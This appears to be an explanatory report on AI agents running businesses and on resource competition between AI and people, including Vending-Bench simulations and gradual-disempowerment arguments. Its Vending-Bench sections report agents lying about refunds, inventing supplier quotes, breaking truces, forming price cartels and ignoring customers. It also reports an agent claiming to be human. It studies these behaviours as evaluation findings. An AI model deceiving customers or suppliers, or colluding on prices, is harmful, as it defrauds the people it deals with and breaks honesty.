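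### From an office fridge to a shop with staff

Agents have had more trouble with real businesses. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Anthropic's Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. The first version lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

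Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the second phase, with newer models and better tools, weeks with a loss became rare and the business opened vending machines in New York and London. One of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second agent, which acted as chief executive, was much less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was introduced, but it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, and refunds tripled. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots, which is the problem with AI checkers described earlier.

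The shopkeeper also came close to breaking the law. It offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge, well below California's minimum wage. It was ready to sign a contract for onions at a price fixed in advance until another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. People approved its purchases, stocked the shelves and rescued it from bad deals, so the profitable weeks don't show that it could have run the business alone.

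In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market and put an agent named Luna in charge. Luna received $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices, interviewed about 20 applicants and hired staff. The lease costs $7,500 a month, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Shortly after the opening, Luna predicted a profit within three months, but its owners called this unlikely in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

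The owners were right. Etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that just over $60,000 of the money remained after five months. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and the AI model that managed it cost about the same. Rent for the five months was another $37,500. If Andon Labs pays the AI bill separately, the real loss is closer to $60,000 than $40,000.

Luna made some poor decisions. It charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. It wrote an attendance policy, lost track of it and let an employee arrive late for 17 of 23 shifts. It recommended dismissing the employee only after Andon Labs told it to look for the policy. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The company also had to step in several times because Luna overlooked employment law.

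Andon Labs runs a café in Stockholm in a similar way. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) was optimistic about the café in May, about two weeks after it opened. But *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026) reports that when Andon Labs offered its business software, Pion, to outsiders in September, its own projects on Pion, including the shop, the café, vending machines and radio stations, were still losing money. Another report on the launch, *Andon Labs lance Pion*, says that the vending machine at Anthropic had become profitable by late 2025, and attributes the early losses of the shop and café to rent and wages.

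These cases support the claim that agents can come to run firms, in the limited sense that they already make many of a small firm's decisions and spend its money. Pion gives agents access to bank accounts, email and telephones, and the owner only has to set a general direction. But an agent that loses money has no profits to reinvest. Luna's shop stays open because people are willing to fund it as an experiment, and a normal owner would probably have fired its manager.

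### A simulated year of selling drinks

Agents look much more capable in the same company's simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It has to manage stock, set prices and bargain with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Its score is the money it has at the end, and the published score is an average of five runs. The table combines the September 2026 leaderboard with two earlier results from *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*.

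| Model | Developer | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | $8,018 |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | $9,047 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |

Five runs are too few to separate models with similar scores, such as Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, but the overall improvement is large. When Andon Labs released the original test in late 2024, every model failed, and one tried to report a financial crime to the FBI. Newer agents can keep a simple business going for a simulated year. This is evidence that agents could run firms, but weak evidence about real profits. GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into 31 times as much in the simulation, while Luna, running a real shop, lost money in less than half a year.

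Some of the simulated profit came from dishonesty. Claude Opus 4.6 falsely told a customer that it had processed a refund, and it misled suppliers about its past purchases. Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents sell from machines at the same location. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes a contest in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 each had instructions to make more money than the others. Opus 5 invented rival quotes to get better prices from suppliers. It broke 11 truces with its competitors, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 refunded customers only $8.54 in six runs, and in one run it reasoned that ignoring customers' emails would save money and carried no clear penalty.

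GPT-5.6 Sol also acted dishonestly. Reece (2026) quotes an account of how it persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50, then charged $2.14 itself. It gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin on each bottle to become the cheapest seller. This was good for customers, since a price agreement can't keep prices high for long if its members break it.

### Does cheating pay?

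Models of selection among agents suggest that dishonesty would spread if dishonest agents earned more, because firms would copy the most profitable agents. The evidence so far on whether dishonest agents earn more is mixed. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less often than earlier models and made less money. The company's co-founder Lukas Petersson has also said that more ruthless models were more profitable in its tests. But GPT-5.6 Sol won its contest with Opus 5 even though it paid customers $655 in refunds, over 70 times as much as Opus 5 did.

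In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in five Arena runs, and it finished behind its more honest rivals, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. In other simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, two equally collusive models would differ by that much about one time in ten.

Fable 5's written reasoning is more revealing than the count. It rejected price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a price agreement it could pass off as "market stabilization". Elsewhere it reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. It refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. An agent that knows its customers are simulated may behave better with real ones, but a company that relied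 on this would be taking a considerable risk.

These results support the claim that agents' aims can conflict with people's interests. The customers who didn't get their refunds lost money to an agent that was doing its job for its owner, so this was a failure of social alignment more than owner alignment. People were able to reduce the problem, but only temporarily. Deception declined in Opus 4.8 after Anthropic took Andon Labs' findings into account in training, then returned in Fable 5.

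### Prices that rise without a meeting

Price-fixing is one of the simplest ways for agents to reduce people's purchasing power. If a drink costs sellers $1.50 and competition would bring its price down to $1.60, an agreed minimum price of $2.15 makes customers pay 55 cents more per drink.

The forum post *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes simulated auctions with three buyers and three sellers over eight rounds. All the language models tested used private messages to form cartels and enforce minimum prices. Messages like these leave evidence, and competition law already forbids such agreements.

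High prices are harder to deal with when the agents setting them exchange no messages. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello had simple learning programs repeatedly set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge more than competing firms normally would. If one cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and then both gradually raised them again. This retaliation made undercutting unprofitable, even though the programs never communicated. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found similarly high prices in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) when they gave the task to agents based on GPT-4. The agents' instructions didn't mention collusion, and small changes in wording affected how high the prices went.

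Chiu and colleagues' freelance agents did the opposite and undercut each other as soon as they could see winning prices. They competed with many rivals for separate jobs, whereas two sellers who meet every day can easily punish each other for undercutting. Agents may therefore lower pay in crowded markets and keep prices high in concentrated ones, which would hurt people who sell their work in the former and buy their food in the latter. No experiment has yet tested both effects in the same economy.

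### Bargaining on behalf of people

Most people may first take part in an agent economy as customers with their own agents. In December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and let Claude agents buy and sell the employees' belongings for them, without asking them to approve any deal. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then exchanged the goods, and on average they considered the deals fair.

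Anthropic ran three more versions of the market, in which no goods changed hands. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of being represented by the large model Claude Opus 4.5 or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. The average price was about $20, and for the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The same buyer agreed to pay $65 for one seller's broken folding bike when Opus represented the seller, and $38 when Haiku did.

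People hardly noticed the difference between the models, rating Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference, so people with a weaker agent couldn't compensate by giving it tougher instructions.

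The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading with colleagues, and the sums were small. The result still shows how loyal agents could widen inequality. If richer people and firms can afford better agents, they gain a little on every trade, and the losers have no reason to complain. Competition would also favour those who buy the strongest agent available, which supports the claim that competition spreads such agents.

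One participant told her agent it could buy itself a gift for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3. This is the closest any agent in these experiments came to spending real money on itself.

Agents may also choose badly in ways that favour automated sellers. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which customers' agents look for services and businesses' agents make offers. All the models tested strongly tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. In a market like that, a firm whose staff approve each offer could lose to a worse firm that replies instantly, even if human approval cost nothing. It would be at the same disadvantage as the cement company that kept a human manager.

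### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash is the real case that Critch and Russell compare to a production web. A joint report by two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the afternoon in New York:

- **2:32 p.m.** A mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to account for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
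- **2:41.** High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, had bought many of the contracts and now began to sell them too. The futures fell about 3% in four minutes.
- **2:45:13.** As other buyers disappeared, these firms passed contracts rapidly back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.
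- **2:45:28.** The futures exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds. When it resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover.
- **2:45 to 3:00.** Many programs that traded individual shares had shut themselves down because of the sudden price changes. With few serious offers left, some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. By about 3:00, most prices were back near their earlier levels.

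The selling program created a feedback loop because it treated high trading volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, it would try to sell 9,000 in the next. If programs then passed the same contracts around twice as fast, it would try to sell 18,000, even though there were no new buyers. Other causes may have contributed. In 2016 a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, pleaded guilty to placing large orders that he meant to cancel, which American prosecutors said had helped to bring prices down that day.

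The crash ended within minutes because the programs depended on an exchange that could stop them, and a five-second pause gave others time to act. The companies were also worth as much as before, so investors had good reason to buy their shares when prices fell too far. After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades. Regulators approved trading pauses for individual shares the following month.

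This counts against the claim that nobody could reverse the harm, but only for harm of a similar kind. The crash was obvious, it cost powerful investors money, and one organisation could interrupt it. A network of automated firms that slowly bought up land would cause no alarm, and its rising profits would give its investors little reason to want a pause. Its effects would also be harder to undo than a share trade, because closing a factory after ten years doesn't bring back the farm that used to be there, while cancelling a trade gives the seller their shares back.

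## Is AI already taking resources from people?

An agent like Luna controls little more than a shop's bank account, but it runs in data centres that need electricity, chips, water and land. Data centres also handle video, email and ordinary business software, so AI accounts for only part of what they use.

### Electricity

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, according to *Energy demand from AI* by the International Energy Agency (IEA). A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, the unit on household bills. In 2025, data centres used 485 TWh, or about 1.7%. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* puts the growth at 17%, compared with 3% for all electricity, so data centres accounted for about a twelfth of the growth in world demand. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that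 they will use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the total.

The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every ordinary web search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But a request to an agent or video generator can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query, and more people use these tools every year.

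Because data centres cluster in certain places, they use about 4.5% of electricity in the United States as a whole but more than 20% in Virginia. *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026) reports a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory forecast that the national share will reach 9.5% to 15% by 2030.

### Why a new data centre can lower its neighbours' bills

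Suppose a town uses 100 million kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year. Its power lines and power station cost $10 million a year however much electricity the town uses, and fuel costs 5 cents per kWh, so electricity costs 15 cents per kWh. A data centre then doubles demand. The utility has to run less efficient generators, which raises the fuel cost to 7 cents per kWh. But the fixed cost is now spread over twice as much electricity, so it falls from 10 cents per kWh to 5, and everyone pays 12 cents per kWh.

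If the town needs new power lines and another power station, at a cost of $14 million a year, the price rises to 19 cents instead. It stays at 12 cents if the data centre pays the $14 million itself.

Until 2024, American households seem on average to have been closer to the first case. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) found that 10% more data-centre capacity lowered average household electricity prices by about 0.4%. Developers tend to build where power is cheap, so the paper used the 1947 plan for the interstate highways to isolate the effect of the data centres themselves. Fibre-optic cables follow the highways and data centres follow the cables, but the plan shouldn't affect today's electricity prices in any other way, once the comparison allows for each state's population and output.

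They calculate that this made household rates 6% lower from 2019 to 2024. Their estimate using only data from those years implies about 3%. The highway plan is also a fairly weak predictor of where data centres went over the full period, and because the plan never changes, using it can't rule out that other lasting differences between states explain the result. Watten works at EPRI, a research institute that gets much of its money from power companies. The study is better evidence that data centres didn't raise household prices on average than that they lowered them by any particular amount.

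*Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) found that data centres did raise wholesale prices, which utilities pay to generators, by 2% to 6% on average from 2021 to 2025. It modelled which power stations would have run in each hour with and without data centres. The finding is compatible with lower bills, because the model includes the rise in fuel cost from 5 to 7 cents but not the fall in fixed cost per kWh.

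Economists at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania found that data centres raised household electricity prices slightly. They compared prices at 42 utilities serving 385 data centres with an estimate of what prices would have been without the added data centres. According to Market Business News' *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*, the data centres added 0.17 cents per kWh to household prices between 2020 and 2025, about 4% of the total rise, and 0.54 cents to industrial prices. The economists linked the increases to data centres that rent space to other firms and saw no clear effect from those of the largest technology companies.

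### What changed in 2025

American electricity prices had roughly kept pace with inflation for years, but in 2025 they rose 2.5% faster, according to E&E News' *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate*. In Virginia, price rises up to 2024 had been close to the national average. Household prices there rose more than 13% in the year to July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Data centres are not the only cause, and *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and The Brattle Group, also points to higher natural gas prices. It finds that prices have historically fallen in states with growing demand, but cites the PJM power market as a sign that this may not last.

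PJM Interconnection runs the grid that serves Virginia and all or part of twelve other states. Through auctions, it pays power companies to have generators ready in a future year. If it expects data centres to push demand above supply, the auction price jumps, and customers start paying more before the data centres open. Utility Dive reports that PJM's independent market monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the December 2025 auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centres, including about $6.2 billion to data centres not yet built.

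Through these auctions, existing and expected data centres added $10.48 per megawatt-hour (1,000 kWh) to PJM's wholesale price in the first seven months of 2026, or 9% of the total, according to Utility Dive (2026). A household that uses 1,000 kWh a month would pay $10.48 more each month if its supplier passed on the whole amount. The monitor's figure leaves out any effect of data centres on fuel costs and power lines.

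*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia et al., 2026) models what would happen in Texas if developers completed all 371 data-centre projects they have announced for 2030. Household power would cost 1.64 cents per kWh more from May to October, with about two thirds of the increase coming from wholesale prices and the rest from new power lines. If companies could build gas power stations beside the data centres, the increase would be 0.92 cents. Many announced projects are never built, but even a quarter of the planned capacity would cause 60% of the wholesale increase.

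In Indiana, data centres may lower household electricity bills rather than raise them. The utility NIPSCO estimates that its agreements with data centres could eventually save households $7 to $9 a month, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How much are data centers affecting your electric bill?*, though this is the company's forecast about its own contracts.

| Source of the estimate | Place and period | Change in a monthly bill of $150 for 1,000 kWh |
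|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | United States, 2019–2024 | $5 to $9 lower |
| Harvard and Pennsylvania economists | 42 utilities, 2020–2025 | $1.70 higher |
| PJM's market monitor | PJM, January–July 2026 | About $10 higher, if suppliers pass it all on |
| Zhou and colleagues | Texas, summer 2030 | $9 to $16 higher |
| NIPSCO | Indiana, future years | $7 to $9 lower (for its average customer) |

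### Who pays for the power lines

In 2025, data centres caused $8.25 billion of costs on four American grids and paid $3.12 billion, or 38%, according to a Cornell University study in *Nature Energy* that Kantra reports in *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs*. Other customers paid the remaining $5.13 billion. Grid operators often divide costs according to past consumption, and data centres that haven't opened yet have none.

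CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* adds that households caused just under $3.5 billion of the costs but paid more than $16 billion, a gap of at least $12.5 billion. Data centres account for less than half of that gap, because even if households had covered all of the $5.13 billion, other users would have caused the remaining $7 billion or more.

Households in New Jersey and Pennsylvania also help pay for power lines that serve data centres in Virginia. Wholesale electricity prices rose by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and nearly 17% around Dallas, but did not change significantly in New York, which has fewer data centres.

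### How long the power shortage could last

High prices encourage companies to build power stations, but new supply arrives slowly. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and buyers may now wait as long as seven years for one. PJM fell short of its target for reserve capacity by about 210 megawatts in one auction and 6,520 in the next, Utility Dive reports. In *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) say that obstacles outside the market are holding back new supply. High auction prices can't remove those obstacles, so customers may pay more for years without getting many more power stations. Kay and colleagues calculate that wholesale prices could rise by about 20% by 2028 with moderate construction of data centres, and by 50% if developers build every data centre they propose and use them heavily.

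Data centres could also reduce the need for new equipment by using less power at the busiest times. The Cornell researchers estimate that cutting back for 22 hours a year could avoid some costly upgrades.

Utilities could later end up with too much supply. If they build for data centres that never arrive, their other customers have to pay for the unused equipment. In the town example, if the utility spent the extra $14 million a year and the data centre didn't open, households would pay 29 cents per kWh instead of 15.

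### Memory chips

AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips. It has been in short supply since late 2025, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

The shortage reaches consumers because the companies that make memory for data centres also make it for phones and laptops. A gigabyte of the high-bandwidth memory used in data centres takes up about as much factory capacity as three gigabytes of ordinary memory, so making more of it can leave less for everyone else. Samsung raised its price for a 32-gigabyte module of ordinary memory from $149 in September 2025 to $239 in November. A manufacturer that put one in an $800 laptop and passed on the full increase would charge $890. In December, Micron announced that it would stop selling memory under its consumer brand, Crucial, to concentrate on larger customers such as data centres.

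This is a clear case of machines outbidding people, but it is probably temporary. New chip factories take years to build, but earlier memory shortages, such as the one in 2017 and 2018, ended in a glut and falling prices. The shortage would last only if demand from data centres kept growing faster than manufacturers could add factories.

### Water and land

American data centres directly consumed about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023, mostly for cooling, or around 0.02% of the fresh water the country withdraws in a year. The power stations that supply them use many times as much water as the data centres use directly. The share can be far higher locally. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Operators can save water with sealed cooling systems, but these often need more electricity.

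Data centres also take up farmland. Meta's data centre in Richland Parish, Louisiana, occupies 2,250 acres of former farmland. A thousand sites that size would cover about a quarter of one percent of American farmland. For now, data centres threaten particular fields and wells more than the national supply of food or water. Developers can build elsewhere if a county is crowded.

### Young workers

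The best-known evidence on jobs comes from the 2025 study by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, mentioned earlier. They use records from ADP, which processes payrolls for millions of American workers, to compare young workers in occupations that AI could affect strongly, such as programming, with young workers in less exposed ones. They adjust for changes that affect a whole firm, so company-wide job cuts caused by poor sales, for example, shouldn't count as an effect of AI.

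By August 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was 19% lower relative to their peers. The same update found no widespread displacement of workers. A 19% gap doesn't have to mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. If each group started with 100 young workers, the exposed group could have shrunk to 81 while the other stayed at 100, or the exposed group could have stayed at 100 while the other grew to 123.

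Wu, however, found no spike in graduate unemployment. Both findings can be true if graduates who would have taken exposed jobs find other work instead. Suppose that out of 1,000 graduates, 300 used to find exposed jobs, 650 found other work and 50 were unemployed. If the number finding exposed jobs falls by 19%, to 243, and the other 57 find other work, unemployment stays at 5%. Those 57 may earn less than they expected, or learn less, but the unemployment rate doesn't measure that.

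Remote work, rather than AI, might explain the gap. Many jobs exposed to AI are also easy to do from home, where beginners get less help from experienced colleagues, so firms may have become less willing to hire them. In their 2025 paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that jobs suited to remote work didn't account for the whole pattern, though remote work could still be a partial cause. A stronger test would follow young workers in firms that adopted AI at different times but had the same rules on working from home.

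Building and running data centres also creates work. The Cornell researchers estimate that each gigawatt of capacity supports about 15,000 jobs across the economy, 2,700 of them directly connected with data centres. Few of these jobs are likely to suit graduates who hoped to become programmers.

### Whose money is it?

Five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise by 75% in 2026, to at least $700 billion. They now invest more than the world spends on producing oil and gas. Their earnings can no longer cover the cost of new data centres, so they also need money from lenders and investors.

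It is hard to tell how much other investment this displaces. If the money would otherwise have gone to shareholders who spent it on holidays, no other investment is lost. But if lenders have only so much to lend, a housing developer may have to pay higher interest or build fewer homes. The signs of displacement are clearer for equipment. A town that needs a turbine to replace an old power station has to join the same queue as the data centres and pay the higher price. Consistent with this, the IEA found that AI had raised the share prices of turbine and electrical equipment makers, but not those of the energy sector as a whole.

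People direct this spending: boards approve the budgets, shareholders and banks supply the money, and the boards could still decide to spend less. In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) collect figures on AI investment, robots and electricity as preconditions for an economy that relies on agents, but acknowledge that they don't directly measure how far people have handed decisions over. The shortages are therefore evidence of competition for resources, not of agents that have escaped their owners' control, though a family's electricity bill rises by the same amount either way.

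Korinek has claimed that something like a machine economy has long been outgrowing the human one. In an interview with the Darden School of Business from around 2018, he said it had grown at double-digit rates for two decades, while the human economy had been fairly stagnant for one decade. Darden's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* gives the period as one decade for both economies.

Korinek counts all investment in machines, whoever decides on it, so the claim doesn't mean that machines have been directing more and more of the spending. Much of the difference in growth may come from prices because, as Korinek notes, the things machines need have become cheaper faster than the things people need. Suppose spending on computers and spending on household goods both rise by 4% a year. If computers get 10% cheaper each year and household goods get 2% more expensive, the quantity of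 computers grows by about 16% a year and the quantity of household goods by about 2%, even though each still gets the same share of the money.

Technology companies spent $20 billion on server farms in 2018. The five largest invested 20 times that amount in 2025, though the later figure also includes other kinds of investment.

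## Could owners, voters and governments stop it?

People still approve the budgets for data centres, own the companies that build them and elect the governments that license them. The scenario's fifth claim is that nobody would use these powers in time. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give the fullest argument for this claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think AI could gradually replace people in so many roles that people lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

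### Why institutions have served people

According to Kulveit and colleagues, people keep institutions working for them in two ways. They act deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting. They also have influence because institutions can't run without them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy and workers receive about 60% of the income, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. Kulveit and colleagues consider the second kind of influence more important, and easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

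Suppose, for example, that a country spends $1 billion a year on schools, and its better-educated workers later pay $1.5 billion more in tax. Even a finance minister who cared nothing about children would keep the schools open. Once machines do the work, the extra tax disappears, and the schools depend on voters wanting them. Governments have also needed soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials, who can decline to enforce a cruel rule. If AI took over those jobs too, a government could ignore its citizens at much less risk.

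Economic power can then weaken political control. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of those profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues think this would not solve the problem, because households would come to depend for their income on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

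### States that live on oil

Some governments already get most of their money from oil instead of taxes on their people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states. Their citizens have less to bargain with, because the government doesn't need their taxes, and the oil money can buy the loyalty of the army and powerful families.

Governments that don't need their people's taxes vary in how well they treat them. Saudi Arabia doesn't tax wages, gives its citizens free health care and employs many of them, but they can't vote the government out. In Equatorial Guinea, which has had the same president since 1979, oil made the country rich in the 1990s, but most people stayed poor. Such a government may still look after its people, but they have little say in whether it does.

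Norway, the best-known exception, was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969. It puts its oil income into a public fund, and a rule limits how much the government may spend from it each year. Botswana has held elections since independence in 1966 despite relying heavily on diamonds, and in 2024 voters removed the party that had governed for all 58 years. Researchers also disagree about the general pattern. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that countries did not usually become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil had helped autocrats since about 1980, after governments had taken over the industry from foreign companies.

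Some of the countries that lead in AI are established democracies, so Norway is a more hopeful comparison for them than Saudi Arabia. But Norway's fund pays for only about a quarter of the state budget. Norwegians still work, pay high taxes and serve in the army, so their government still needs them. Every oil state has needed workers and soldiers, even if many came from abroad. The comparison with oil states therefore supports the claim that a government listens less to its citizens when it needs them less, but it can't show what would happen if the government didn't need them at all.

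### When one country holds back

A government that wants to limit AI also has to consider its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues fear that if only some countries limit it, the strongest economies will be those whose people have the least power.

How far a careful country falls behind depends on whether its rules slow growth or only add a cost. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size. If rules hold one of them to 3% growth a year while the other grows by 6%, the second is about twice as large after 24 years and four times as large after 48. If the rules instead cost a tenth of output every year without slowing growth, the careful country stays a tenth smaller. A law that required a person to approve every investment might slow growth, because it would slow reinvestment. Reserving some farmland for food would probably just add a cost.

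A rule's effect also depends on whether companies can escape it by moving. Companies can get around a country's ban on data centres by building them abroad and selling the same services back to it. Moving the data centres wouldn't avoid a tax or regulation on the services that residents buy, and few companies would give up a large market to avoid a small charge. Small countries have less of this leverage. Even a large market doesn't help a government that expects a rival's automated army to defeat its own, and this military competition may be the hardest kind to resist.

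### Does the argument need disloyal machines?

In the online essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic accepts that most people could lose power this way but doubts that everyone could, unless the AI is misaligned. If machines do all the work and own nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Competition might push an owner to stop supervising her agent, but even if she only tells it to make as much money as possible, she still owns the proceeds.

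One critic argued that even AI systems that earned wages might not get rich. Suppose an agent earns $2 an hour and costs $1.50 an hour to run. People would start more copies until competition pushed the pay down to about $1.50, which would leave the agents nothing to save. If that didn't happen, governments could tax the agents' income at more than 50%. A commenter replied that some companies earn more than their costs for decades because of their size or their networks, and that some AI systems could do the same. The critic conceded that pay wouldn't fall to the cost of running the machines, but expected it to come close.

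The critic also doubts that the people who control AI would give up power. A few governments and companies lead in AI, and perhaps dozens of people control them. If AI is aligned, these people will have truthful advisers to warn them, and they deal with each other often enough to punish anyone who breaks an agreement. The process would also be slow enough to watch and correct, with help from millions of AI researchers. The critic guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power in a few hands.

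Kulveit replied in the comments that much depends on the meaning of "aligned". If it means that AI does what its developer wants, he thinks people could still lose control, because a ministry's AI would serve the ministry rather than the minister. Britain's tax office collects money in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how the government spends it. People might have just as little say over income that machines earned in their names. Another commenter objected that British kings didn't lose their power quietly, since Charles I was beheaded and James II was deposed. Later monarchs gave up their remaining power more peacefully, but they knew what had happened to those two kings.

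Other replies argued that a theft or a change in the law does far more damage when nobody earns a wage. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. People also can't always buy the assets they need. One commenter pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic, though Anthropic's flotation has since allowed them to buy its shares. The critic's defenders added that such restrictions would restrict AI systems at least as much, so they favour a few well-connected people over everyone else rather than machines over people.

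The two sides come closest to agreeing about what happens if faithful AI is slower. Suppose developers learn to build fully faithful agents, but these work 20% more slowly than agents that are faithful only on tasks their owners can check. Competition could then spread the faster agents even though everybody knew how to build fully faithful ones. The critic would call this misalignment, a defender of *Gradual Disempowerment* would say that competition caused it, and both could be right. The critic wrote a similar story in which about 20 AI companies compete and agents end up keeping more than 99% of the value for their own purposes, passing the rest to their owners. The critic found the story more convincing than expected, but still thought such a large change in people's attitudes unlikely.

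For someone who owns nothing, the dispute matters less than it seems, because the critic agrees that faithful AI might protect only a small group. But it still affects how to respond, because if some people stayed in control, the rest could still bargain with them, vote against them or tax them.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, is more pessimistic than either side. He thinks people would gradually lose control by default even if developers aligned AI with its users, and he doubts that people would survive this for long.

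The most hopeful reply to him is that growth would make the share of output needed to support people very small. If 100 units of goods a year were enough for everyone to live well and the economy produced 100,000, supporting people would take only 0.1% of output. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) accepts this for goods that machines can make in quantity. People would also be safe if AI could get everything it wanted without taking what they have. But an AI that can outbid people for land and energy leaves them with less if they fail to reach a bargain with it. AI's gains from trading with people also shrink to zero as it stops depending on them.

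### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues assume AI will advance without interruption while society slides towards disaster almost unopposed. The feedback loops in these accounts only make things worse. But in the past, people who lost out from new machines have organised against them, and that resistance can slow a technology, redirect it or start a wider conflict.

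English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI and won rules on its use. Jedlička expects more such resistance because AI threatens skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were. He adds that if the public blames AI for a round of layoffs, it hardly matters whether AI really caused them. Fear of powerful AI could change its course before it arrives, a turning point he calls a "social singularity". He also expects the outcome to differ between the United States, China and the European Union because their laws and welfare systems are so different.

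These examples are better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. British wages stagnated from about 1790 to 1830, while output per worker grew quickly. The writers' strike succeeded because the studios still needed writers. A strike by people nobody needs would achieve little, so resistance has the best chance early, while employers and armies still depend on people. Jedlička concedes that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that events could follow the gradual story for a long time before unrest broke out.

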